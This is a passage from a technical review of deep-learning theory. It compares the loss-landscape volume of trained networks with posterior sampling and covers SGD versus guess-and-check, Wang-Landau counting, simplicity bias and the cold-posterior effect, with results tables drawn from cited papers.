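Fan and colleagues also varied the training method while keeping the data fixed, and the relationship between volume and accuracy changed direction.

| Change in training | Test accuracy | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Add mislabelled examples | Falls | Shrinks |
| Add correctly labelled examples | Rises | Shrinks |
| Use smaller batches | Rises | Grows |
| Use sharpness-aware minimisation | Rises | Grows |
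| Train for longer on modular arithmetic | Rises | Shrinks |

(Sharpness-aware minimisation reduces the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights.)

Fitting extra examples places more constraints on the weights, which reduces the volume whether the labels are right or wrong. Wrong labels also lower test accuracy, so volume and accuracy are positively correlated across networks that differ in how many wrong labels they have fitted. Correct labels raise accuracy, so the correlation is negative across networks that differ in how many correct labels they have fitted. Changing the batch size adds no constraints, so it can reveal a different relationship between volume and accuracy.

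Wrong labels shrank the region much more than the same number of correct ones. This makes sense in terms of description length. A network that has learned what a 7 looks like needs little extra information to label another 7 correctly, but more to label it as a 2.

The comparison closest to claim B keeps the data and the training method fixed. Fan and colleagues trained 50 networks from different starting weights on each of four data sets, two from MNIST and two from the swiss roll. The link between volume and test accuracy was noisy and varied with the task and the amount of data. Fan and colleagues suggest that volume matters most when the training set is large enough to represent the task but small enough that networks still differ in accuracy.

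The modular arithmetic result involves grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, while test accuracy rose sharply and the volume shrank steadily. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes the generalising states in grokking as high-entropy and statistically favoured. This need not contradict the shrinking volume, because entropy in that work refers to the total volume of all settings with a given performance, which can be large even if the region around each trained network is small.

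The networks that AdamW finds may also be unusual among the networks in that total. According to *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks sampled from the high-entropy states kept about 95% test accuracy after memorising new noisy data, compared with about 75% for networks trained with AdamW.

### What the estimators can miss

All of these volumes are measured along straight lines, so they leave out any part of a curved valley that lies around a bend. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. Importance sampling might also work better for one network than for another, which would distort comparisons between them, so they also report results without it.

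The order of the volumes in the image experiments seems robust. Fan and colleagues found the same trends when they used only 50 directions and when they lowered the loss threshold. On MNIST, the trends also held without scaling the changes to each layer. The power law is less robust. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 changed the MNIST exponent from −0.18 to −0.26, and removing the scaling changed it to −0.09.

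The volume within a fixed loss threshold also isn't the same as posterior weight, because the estimator counts all parameter settings within the threshold equally. With 60 examples, the ordinary posterior density at an average loss of 0.1 is about 400 times lower than at zero loss, which is trivial compared with the differences in volume. With 60,000 examples, it is lower by a factor of e^6,000.

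Under the Gaussian measure, the volume also depends on the width of the Gaussian. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to the posterior as that width grows without limit. For a network that computes u × v × x, the volume of weights giving each nonzero product uv grows at the same rate, so widening the Gaussian favours none of these products. When the network instead multiplies two square weight matrices, the limit favours low-rank products, which use fewer independent directions. In some ReLU networks, almost all the probability moves to weights that give outputs close to zero. Comparing volumes under a very wide Gaussian can therefore favour some functions over others.

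Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, measure how much low-loss volume lies at each distance from a trained network. They use sequential Monte Carlo, which starts with many random points at a given distance and gradually favours those with low loss. They checked the method on perceptrons with 40 to 320 real-valued weights, where its estimates approached the result of an independent replica calculation as the number of weights grew.

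They then applied the method to networks with about 2,500 weights, each trained to fit 512 examples. As they randomised more of the MNIST labels, the volume fell more steeply close to the trained network. In a similar experiment on artificial data, the volume fell at nearly the same rate at larger distances however mixed the labels were. Two networks can therefore differ greatly in how the volume changes nearby but hardly at all in how it changes further out, and this difference can't be seen from a single number for the size of a region.

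## Whether gradient training behaves like posterior sampling

Almost all networks in use are trained by gradient descent, as were those in the volume experiments. Properties of the posterior can explain these networks' predictive accuracy only if gradient training tends to end up where a posterior draw would.

### Sampling the posterior or only choosing a region

The strong form of this idea is that a trained network is a random draw from the posterior. A weaker form is that training ends in a region with probability roughly proportional to the region's prior volume, but may stop at an atypical point inside it. The weaker form would be enough to extend claim A from posterior draws to trained networks.

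Both forms fail for some simple loss curves. In the one-weight model, suppose the prior is even from 0 to 10, with a broad valley between 1 and 2 and a narrow one between 9 and 9.01, and the loss rises from each valley to a single peak at 5. Gradient descent moves downhill to the valley on its side of the peak, so half of all random starts end in the narrow valley, whereas a posterior draw lands there about once in 101 tries.

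Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, distinguish a solution's volume from its basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. They expect solutions with larger volumes to have larger basins in large networks, because the volumes differ by so many orders of magnitude that the basins probably differ in the same direction. They compare this to the evolution of RNA molecules, which tends to reach the shapes produced by the most genetic sequences because it comes across them first. The argument is heuristic and depends on the differences in volume being huge.

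### Gradient descent on a quadratic loss

Suppose the average loss within a single valley is ½hw², where h is the curvature. With n examples, the posterior is a bell curve around 0 with variance 1/(nh). A gradient step with learning rate η replaces w with (1 − ηh)w. If ηh is between 0 and 2, repeated steps shrink w towards 0 from any starting point, so every run converges to the bottom of the valley, while posterior draws spread out around it.

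Langevin dynamics restores the spread by adding Gaussian noise with variance 2η/n to every step. Once the weight has settled into a steady pattern, its variance v must be the same before and after a step:

v = (1 − ηh)²v + 2η/n, which gives v = 1 / [nh(1 − ηh/2)].

For a small learning rate this is the posterior variance, whatever the curvature. At ηh = 0.1 it is about 5% too large.

SGD has its own noise, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient, but this noise doesn't make it sample from the posterior. If the model is correct and the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the variance of a single example's gradient near the minimum is about h. A batch of B examples then adds noise with variance η²h/B to each step. Solving for v as before gives about η/(2B), which doesn't depend on the curvature. So SGD spreads equally far along flat and sharp directions, whereas the posterior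 spreads further along flat ones.

The next table gives the standard deviation of the weight for 1,000 examples, batches of 10 and a learning rate of 0.002.

| Method | Curvature 1 | Curvature 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.032 | 0.0032 |
| Gradient descent | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient descent with Langevin noise | 0.032 | 0.0033 |
| SGD | 0.010 | 0.011 |

SGD's distribution is about three times narrower than the posterior in the flat direction and three times wider in the sharp one. If a network fits every example perfectly under squared error, each example's gradient is zero, so the batch noise vanishes and SGD stops moving, as plain gradient descent would.

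Langevin noise also eventually visits each valley in proportion to its posterior probability, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of training examples, n, times the height of the barrier between valleys. With 1,000 examples and a barrier 0.05 above the valley floor, the exponential factor is e^50. Mingard and colleagues warn that analogies between SGD and such equilibrium processes may hold only on "prohibitively long time-scales".

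In one case, gradient descent gives exact posterior draws without any noise. In the earlier model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on the input (1, 1) with correct output 2, every gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value while the sum moves to 2. If the starting weights come from the Gaussian prior, the difference is independent of the sum, so it has the same distribution as in the posterior and each run ends at an exact posterior draw. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that covers linear regression more generally.

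The result depends on the scale of the starting weights. If every run starts at (0, 0) instead, every run ends at (1, 1), which is the posterior average. In the earlier calculation, the expected squared error of the average was a third of that of a single draw. So on the same loss, gradient descent can match the posterior or do better than a draw from it.

### How often SGD and the posterior reach the same function

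For real networks, Mingard and colleagues compared predictions instead of weights. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, repeating this a million times with the same 10,000 MNIST images but new random initial weights. They stopped each run once the network classified all the training images correctly. They then recorded its labels for 100 test images and counted each of the 2^100 (about 10³⁰) possible patterns of labels as one function. For the posterior, they drew a million samples from the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide random networks.

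The two sets of samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. For the most common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar but often looser matches with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and with a recurrent network on film reviews.

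The match became much worse when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the posterior samples, but only 24.3% of the training runs. The weaker match fits the heuristic argument, since label noise makes the differences in volume smaller and leaves more room for other influences. Posterior samples also predicted far better than SGD, with an average test error of 5.8% compared with 13.4%.

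Even with clean labels, a close match on a logarithmic scale can hide differences that matter in practice. When Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network with Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. They regard these as second-order effects, which help with tuning a network but don't explain why networks generalise at all.

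The agreement is also less surprising than 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a whole pattern is close to a product of 100 separate error rates. Two methods with similar error rates on each image will therefore agree on the probabilities of whole patterns. The agreement is still good evidence that SGD and the posterior favour mostly the same predictions. It doesn't show that SGD samples weights from the posterior, or that its chance of ending in a connected region depends on the region's volume, because each function's probability is a sum over all the weight settings that compute it.

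Pakman and colleagues object that the infinite-width approximation doesn't apply to practical networks, as do Peleg and Hein (2024) in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. Avoiding the approximation requires random solutions of finite networks.

### Versions of the volume hypothesis

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks without gradients, using methods such as guess-and-check, which draws random weights until some fit the data. They found that generalisation didn't depend strongly on the choice of optimiser. Their explanation, the volume hypothesis, was that solutions that generalise well occupy larger volumes of parameter space, so any reasonable method is likely to find them.

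Later papers use the name for different claims. Pakman and colleagues use it for the claim that most of the volume with zero training error has low test error, which guess-and-check can test without training anything by gradient descent. A second claim is that SGD and random sampling generalise equally well, and testing it requires comparing the two. Fan and colleagues use the name for a third claim, that the minima found by training tend to have larger volumes than those it doesn't find. Testing this requires measuring the volume around individual networks.

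If most random solutions were good but SGD's solutions were better still, that would support the first claim and refute the second.

### Guess-and-check after a better start for SGD

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens, collecting 2,000 networks from each method. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8%. With standard starting weights, scaled to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check's accuracy hardly changed, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change the labels it predicts.

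A network with large starting weights produces large outputs, so once it labels the training images correctly, its loss and gradients are close to zero. SGD then nearly stops, even if the decision boundary is very close to some of the images. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from the images.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already had zero training error, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. The good solutions must therefore occupy a small part of the zero-error volume on this task. Random solutions still do far better than the 50% expected by chance. The architecture accounts for about 33 percentage points above that baseline, and properly initialized SGD adds about 13 more.

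Part of that extra gain may come from the loss rather than from gradient descent. Guess-and-check counts all zero-error solutions equally, whereas SGD lowers the cross-entropy, which keeps falling as correct answers become more confident. A posterior based on cross-entropy would also favour confident correct answers. But the loss doesn't seem to explain all of the gain. After a single pass through the data, SGD networks had normalised losses similar to those of the random solutions, and at equal loss they were still more accurate.

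The two papers also normalise the loss differently to remove the effect of scaling up the weights. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the product of the layers' norms. Peleg and Hein argue that this product overestimates how steeply the output can change, by an amount that depends on the network's width, so they divided by the steepest slope they found on the training and test images. At a fixed loss, random solutions improve with width under the first normalisation but get worse under the second.

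Average test accuracy needs no normalisation, so Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on it. In three architectures, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, widening the network improved SGD's accuracy but barely changed that of guess-and-check, and the share of random networks that fitted the data stayed constant. Adding layers made random solutions worse and did not help SGD. These results come from two-class tasks with at most 32 training images, and Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth hurts with more data.

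### Wang-Landau sampling

The limit is 32 images because guessing would take too many tries with larger sets. A random labelling is right about once in 4 billion tries for 32 two-class examples, and once in 10^600 for 600 ten-class examples. Counting every setting of the weights is also impractical. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Density of states in neural networks* that a perceptron with only 100 binary weights has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, which would take more than 10¹³ years to visit at one per nanosecond.

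Wang-Landau sampling, a method from statistical physics, estimates how many settings have each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q without visiting them all. Write g(A, Q) for the current estimate of that number. The method works as follows:

1. Start with g = 1 for every combination and a multiplication factor f of about 2.7.
2. Flip a few weights at random and calculate the new accuracies.
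3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply g for the current combination by f, whether or not the change was accepted, and add one to a tally of visits.
5. When the tally is nearly level across all combinations, replace f with its square root, clear the tally and continue. Stop when f is extremely close to 1.

Suppose a million settings have one combination of accuracies and a single setting has another. An unguided walk would spend nearly all its time among the million. Here, every visit to them raises their g, which makes the walk more likely to accept a move to the single setting. The walk visits the two combinations equally often only when their values of g have a ratio of about a million to one, which is the ratio of the true counts.

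### High-volume states that beat trained networks

In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) applied the method to tiny networks with real-valued weights, using volume instead of a count. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units and learned to separate two arms of a spiral from 40 training points. At each level of training loss, Zhang calculated the average test accuracy over the whole volume and compared it with the average for 100 networks trained by Adam to the same loss. Across eight combinations of network size and training time, the trained networks averaged 71–78%, while the volume averages were 83–87%.

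*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to four larger learning tasks. It used molecular dynamics, which speeds up sampling by treating the slope of the loss as a force on the weights. The published version (2026) reports that high-entropy (high-volume) states generally outperform states reached by SGD and similar methods, and that the advantage is larger in narrow networks. According to Pakman and colleagues, the high-volume states performed about as well as or better than highly optimised SGD in many of the models, but in one example the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

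These results support the first version of the volume hypothesis and count against the second, because SGD does worse than random sampling. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* offers a possible reason. It compares gradient training to cooling a material so fast that it sets as a glass. On this account, the network gets stuck in a state that generalises poorly, even though better states occupy more volume.

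### Between 30 and 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict, since Peleg and Hein had used very few examples and Yang and colleagues had used many more. They ran Wang-Landau sampling on three networks with binary weights, each trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The base network had about 76,000 weights, a deeper network added a convolutional layer, and a wider one had about 152,000 weights. To save time, they let several walkers explore overlapping ranges of accuracy and swap weight settings, but the longest run still took 645 hours.

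A parameter setting drawn at random from those with no training errors would almost always score close to one particular test accuracy, because the volume of such settings peaks sharply there. The table compares this accuracy with that reached by gradient training, which used Adam on either the full training set or small batches.

| Data and network | Training images | Random solution | Full-batch training | SGD | Lead of SGD in points |
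|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| MNIST, base | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| MNIST, base | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 30 | 29.5% | 55.2% | 46.2% | 16.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 300 | 70.5% | 78.8% | 77.0% | 6.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 600 | 72.9% | 85.5% | 80.0% | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 30 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 58.0% | 27.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 300 | 68.7% | 84.1% | 83.6% | 14.9 |
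| MNIST, wider | 600 | 77.1% | 89.0% | 87.3% | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 24.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 7.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 30 | 32.4% | 53.6% | 49.9% | 17.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 300 | 61.5% | 72.8% | 67.6% | 6.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 600 | 65.6% | 71.0% | 72.4% | 6.8 |
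| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 30 | 33.4% | 61.2% | 59.0% | 25.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 300 | 62.0% | 77.5% | 76.9% | 14.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 600 | 68.1% | 79.6% | 79.8% | 11.7 |

SGD's lead falls steeply between 30 and 300 images in all six cases. Between 300 and 600, it keeps falling in three cases and rises by 0.6 to 1.1 points in the other three. Those rises are smaller than the reported uncertainty of the SGD scores, so it is unclear whether the lead is still shrinking. The gap with full-batch training widens only for the deeper network on MNIST.

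The trend also depends on how we measure the gap. On MNIST with the base network, random solutions made 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch training with 30 training images (71.5% against 41.3%) and 2.2 times as many with 600 (25.0% against 11.5%). This ratio also rises for the other two networks on MNIST, but it falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient training matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This fits most of their measurements but only partly reconciles the earlier studies. Random solutions never outperform SGD in the table, whereas Yang and colleagues found that they often do. With just 40 training points, Zhang's random states also beat trained networks, although 40 points may be plenty for a two-dimensional spiral. How much gradient training matters probably depends on the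 number of examples relative to the difficulty of the task.

The binary weights are another reason for caution, because they may partly explain the gap between random and trained solutions. Algorithms for the binary perceptron also find better solutions than typical posterior draws, and networks with real-valued weights may behave differently. Pakman and colleagues say they chose binary weights and moderate sizes to make the counting possible, not to imitate modern large-scale training.

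### A case where gradient descent is provably needed

The experiments also disagree about width and depth. As width increased, random solutions got worse in Zhang's spiral networks, stayed about the same for Peleg and Hein, and mostly improved for Pakman and colleagues. Extra depth helped in Zhang's study, hurt in Peleg and Hein's, and had mixed effects in Pakman and colleagues'.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a model simple enough for proofs in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*. The learner must recover a hidden matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. It writes its guess as a product of several weight matrices, optionally with a nonlinear function between them. The number of matrices is the depth, and their inner size is the width. In the experiments, the hidden matrix had 25 entries and the learner had 15 measurements,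 so ten independent combinations of the entries remained unknown. Recovery was possible only because the hidden matrix had rank one, meaning that a single column and a single row determine all of it.

As the width grows, guess-and-check becomes no better than a random draw that ignores the data. The entries of a very wide random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so the measured combinations of entries carry no information about the unmeasured ones. For Gaussian weights and width k, the measurements change the probability of a good result by at most a constant times 1/√k. By contrast, gradient descent from small starting weights provably recovers the matrix in the two-layer linear case if the measurements are suitable. This was the first proof that gradient descent can be necessary for good generalisation.

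Greater depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so nearly all the guesses that fit the measurements are close to the hidden matrix. The probability of a bad result falls in proportion to 1/depth. This result requires a linear network, a rescaling of the weights, and a hidden matrix of rank one. The prior works here because it favours matrices of low rank, so it would be a poor prior for a hidden matrix of high rank.

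Different inputs explain why the theorem on width seems to conflict with Mingard and colleagues, whose infinitely wide networks generalised well. In the theorem, each column of the matrix is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. No two of these inputs overlap, so a wide random network gives independent outputs for them. Two images of the digit 7 share many pixels, so the same kind of network gives them similar outputs, and the label of one helps predict the other's label.

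Both theorems have unknown constants, so they don't give definite conclusions about a network of a particular size. The result on width also fixes the allowed training loss in advance, so it does not show whether guess-and-check would do better if the allowed loss shrank as the network grew.

### Simplicity bias and the charge of tautology

Pakman and colleagues call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation of why solutions generalise. It is tautological for random solutions, because saying that solutions that generalise well fill most of the volume only restates that a random solution generalises well. It is ill-defined because generalisation also depends on data outside the training set.

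The charge is fair against the hypothesis as an explanation, because it lacks a reason why the good solutions should have more volume. But the hypothesis also makes a testable prediction, that random solutions do as well as those found by SGD. This could have been true of the binary networks with 30 images, and it was badly wrong.

Simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions, supplies one. Mingard and colleagues trace it to a general result from algorithmic information theory. If P(f) is again the probability that random weights compute the function f, then approximately

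P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) estimates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. With a = 1, every ten extra bits of description lower the ceiling about a thousandfold.

This is only an upper bound, and a network that produced all functions equally often would also satisfy it. Showing that a particular architecture is biased therefore takes separate evidence. Bias has been proven for a perceptron without a constant term, where every possible division of the inputs into two classes by number is equally likely. With seven binary inputs there are 128 input patterns, and the perceptron gives them all the same label about once in 100 draws, compared with about once in 10³⁸ for a function chosen by coin flips. For infinitely wide ReLU networks, the bias towards functions that give most inputs the same label gets stronger with every added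 layer.

On MNIST, Mingard and colleagues measured a function's complexity by the share of test images near its decision boundary. Functions with a smaller share had higher posterior probability and lower test error. This bias has to be enormous to have any effect, because only about one in 10²⁵ of the possible labellings of the 100 test images has three errors or fewer, while more than half have between 47 and 53 errors.

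Simple functions predict well only if the true pattern is simple too. MNIST seems to meet this condition. Mingard and colleagues cite an estimate that its 784-pixel images vary along only about 15 dimensions. Random labels have no simple pattern to find, so a bias towards simple functions doesn't help.

Researchers can change simplicity bias, unlike volume, before they choose a task. Deep networks with certain activation functions, such as tanh, lose the bias when their random weights are large, a condition known as the chaotic regime. According to Pakman and colleagues, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) found that moving networks towards this regime weakened their preference for simple functions and made them generalise worse.

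## Sampling real networks: temperature, averaging and methods that seek wide regions

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks, from infinitely wide ones, or from measurements around networks that gradient descent had already trained. Since 2020, researchers have also sampled the posteriors of ordinary image and text classifiers. The early results seemed to weaken the Bayesian argument, because predictions from the posterior were worse than those of a single trained network and improved when researchers lowered the temperature.

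### Langevin and Hamiltonian sampling

Many Langevin methods add momentum to the noisy, small-batch gradient steps of SGLD, so the weights keep part of their previous movement. Multiplying the variance of the injected noise by T makes such a method sample at temperature T. These methods need little compute, but they are only approximate because the small batches and the finite step size both distort the distribution.

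Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) removes both errors if it runs for long enough. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is the negative logarithm of the posterior, so probable settings lie low. Each new sample takes three steps:

1. Push the ball in a random direction.
2. Let it slide without friction for a fixed time. The path consists of many small steps, each using the gradient on the whole training set.
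3. Compare the ball's total energy (height plus energy of motion) before and after. If the energy has risen by E, keep the new position with probability e^(−E) and otherwise return to the old one. If it hasn't risen, always keep the new position.

A perfect simulation would conserve energy, so the third step only corrects the error caused by the simulation's finite step size. A long slide takes the ball far from where it began, which makes successive samples less alike. But each slide can take tens of thousands of gradient calculations.

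### The cold-posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a Langevin method with momentum on two networks. One was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. The other classified film reviews from the IMDB website as positive or negative. They sampled from

posterior_T(w) ∝ (prior(w) × likelihood(w))^(1/T),

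where T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior and a lower T gives a "cold" one. Setting T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and, for a Gaussian prior, dividing the prior's variance by ten. (The Gibbs posterior cools only the loss, so with a Gaussian prior the two differ only in the width of the prior.)

On CIFAR-10, a single network trained with SGD reached 92.22% accuracy, and averaging over samples from the ordinary posterior (T = 1) did worse. Sampling at lower temperatures improved the average, which is known as the cold-posterior effect. Accuracy rose clearly once T fell below 0.1 and was still better than SGD's at T = 0.0001. On the film reviews, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2.

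The effect is unexpected because averaging at T = 1 gives the best expected predictions when the model and prior are correct. Wenzel and colleagues therefore checked whether their sampler was causing it. On artificial data generated from the prior, T = 1 was best for both their method and HMC, as expected. On the real tasks, changing the batch size did not remove the effect. They also found that several earlier papers had used cooled posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake.

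### Sixty million passes through the data

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on versions of the same two networks. For CIFAR-10 they used 40,960 training images. Each sample took 70,248 steps, each over the full training set, and about an hour on 512 Google TPU chips. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. In total, the computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 to train a network with SGD.

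| Method, at T = 1 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Average of SGLD samples | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Average of HMC samples | 89.6% | 70.9% |

(Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior by giving each weight its own independent bell curve.)

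SGD scored lower here than in the 2020 study partly because Izmailov and colleagues did not use data augmentation, which adds flipped or shifted copies of the training images. On clean images, the ordinary posterior, without cooling, did better than SGD. T = 1 also gave the best results on the film reviews.

These accuracies are for averages, but claims A and B are about single draws. Izmailov and colleagues found that individual HMC samples performed worse than SGD networks, especially on noisy inputs. When they added strong noise to MNIST test images, a single draw classified only about 20% correctly, compared with nearly 60% for an SGD network. Averaging makes up for the weakness of individual draws on clean images but not on corrupted ones. At T = 0.001, HMC did about as well as SGD on the noisy digits.

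Their explanation is that posterior draws fit the training data less well than SGD solutions do. In the quadratic approximation, each curved direction adds T/(2n) to the average training loss of a draw at temperature T. With 100,000 such directions and 50,000 examples, a draw at T = 1 has an extra loss of 1 on average, equal to the loss from giving the correct label a probability of 37%. At T = 0.1 the extra loss is 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 90%. The approximation is crude this far from the minimum, but it explains why a draw from the ordinary posterior of a large network can underfit.

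The chains also give some evidence about the shape of the posterior. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, a single HMC chain produced nearly the same range of predictions as all three chains together. Since an HMC chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated regions, the chains must have moved through connected regions that contain many different predictors. Some weights had clearly different distributions in different chains, so the chains did not explore all of the parameter space.

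Most individual weights varied about as much in the posterior as in the prior. This doesn't show that the regions are enormous, because the same can happen in a very thin region. For example, if the only constraint on 1,000 Gaussian weights is that they add up to a fixed number, each weight keeps 99.9% of its prior variance, even though the set of solutions has zero volume.

### Augmentation, label noise and the prior

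Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the cold-posterior effect on CIFAR-10 to data augmentation. They reran the 2020 sampler with and without augmentation, using two ways of normalising the network's internal signals.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
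| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helps by about four points with augmentation but hurts without it. The film-review task had no augmentation, so the effect there must have had another cause. Using the default settings of the 2020 code, Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5% at T = 1 instead of the original 81%, which suggests the sampler's settings mattered.

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, explained why augmentation has this effect. If the sampler picks one of K versions of an image at random, each version counts as only 1/K of an example in the resulting posterior. If the network's predictions on the different versions are unrelated, the original image has only 1/K of its usual influence. This amounts to sampling at a temperature of K, and cooling to T = 1/K corrects it. If all K versions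 are identical, the image keeps its full influence, and the same correction would count it K times. Real augmentation lies between these cases, so the theory does not give an exact temperature.

A related explanation is that the usual likelihood allows for too much label noise. For a classifier with 100 classes and a uniform prior over its predicted probabilities for one image, observing the label once raises the expected probability of that class to only 2/101, or about 2%. At T = 0.01 the label counts as 100 observations, which raises the expected probability to 101/200, or 50.5%. The higher confidence is more appropriate for CIFAR-10 because nearly all its labels are correct. Kapoor and colleagues tried a likelihood that allows for little noise. With augmentation, it gave close to the best accuracy at T = 1, while the standard likelihood needed T = 0.001.

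*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) attributes the low noise to the way people build data sets. If an image enters the data set only when several labellers agree, its label is stronger evidence than a single opinion, and the correct likelihood is a power of the usual one. This may be part of the explanation, but the cold-posterior effect disappeared on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, even though the data set was just as carefully curated.

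Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect, because networks drawn from their Gaussian prior tended to favour the same few classes for every image. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, however. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, found that this variance barely affects the posterior's confidence. They instead used a prior that directly favours confident predictions on the training images, whatever the labels. At T = 1 with augmentation, this raised training accuracy from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, close to the result of cooling.

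The strongest versions of this prior worked only when sampling began from a network that already fitted every training image. From a random start, accuracy fell to 10%. In a two-dimensional slice through three trained networks, the posterior density was highest at a parameter setting with 10% training accuracy. The good test results may therefore reflect where the chains started rather than the whole posterior.

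All these explanations involve underfitting. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the cold-posterior effect occurs only when the ordinary posterior underfits, and that a cold posterior is an ordinary one for a different prior and likelihood. According to *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026), cooling the likelihood to temperature T in regression is the same as assuming that the noise variance is T times as large. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) accordingly treats the temperature as another parameter to estimate from the data. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) argues that a wrong noise level isn't the whole explanation, and notes that Bayesian inference doesn't readily guarantee good test accuracy.

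The dispute has since narrowed but not ended. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, attribute much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and consider the posterior itself sound. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites work in which the effect persisted without augmentation for some architectures. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures on simplified Atari games and found that colder posteriors scored higher. Augmentation looks like the main cause on CIFAR-10, but probably no single cause explains the effect in every network.

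*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie and Fong, 2024) shows theoretically that once there are enough data for the posterior to concentrate, changing the temperature has no meaningful effect on averaged predictions. Temperature has large effects in neural networks, which suggests that their posteriors are still far from concentrating.

### Fit against volume

Cooling weakens the mechanism behind claim A. In the earlier model with 20 weights and 1,000 examples, the wide minimum had 4.5 × 10^15 times as much posterior mass as the sharp one, despite its higher loss. Cooling to T = 0.2 changes this ratio as much as increasing the number of examples to 5,000, so only about one draw in 50 lands in the wide minimum. At T = 0.1, practically none do. If the two minima had the same loss, cooling would not change the ratio.

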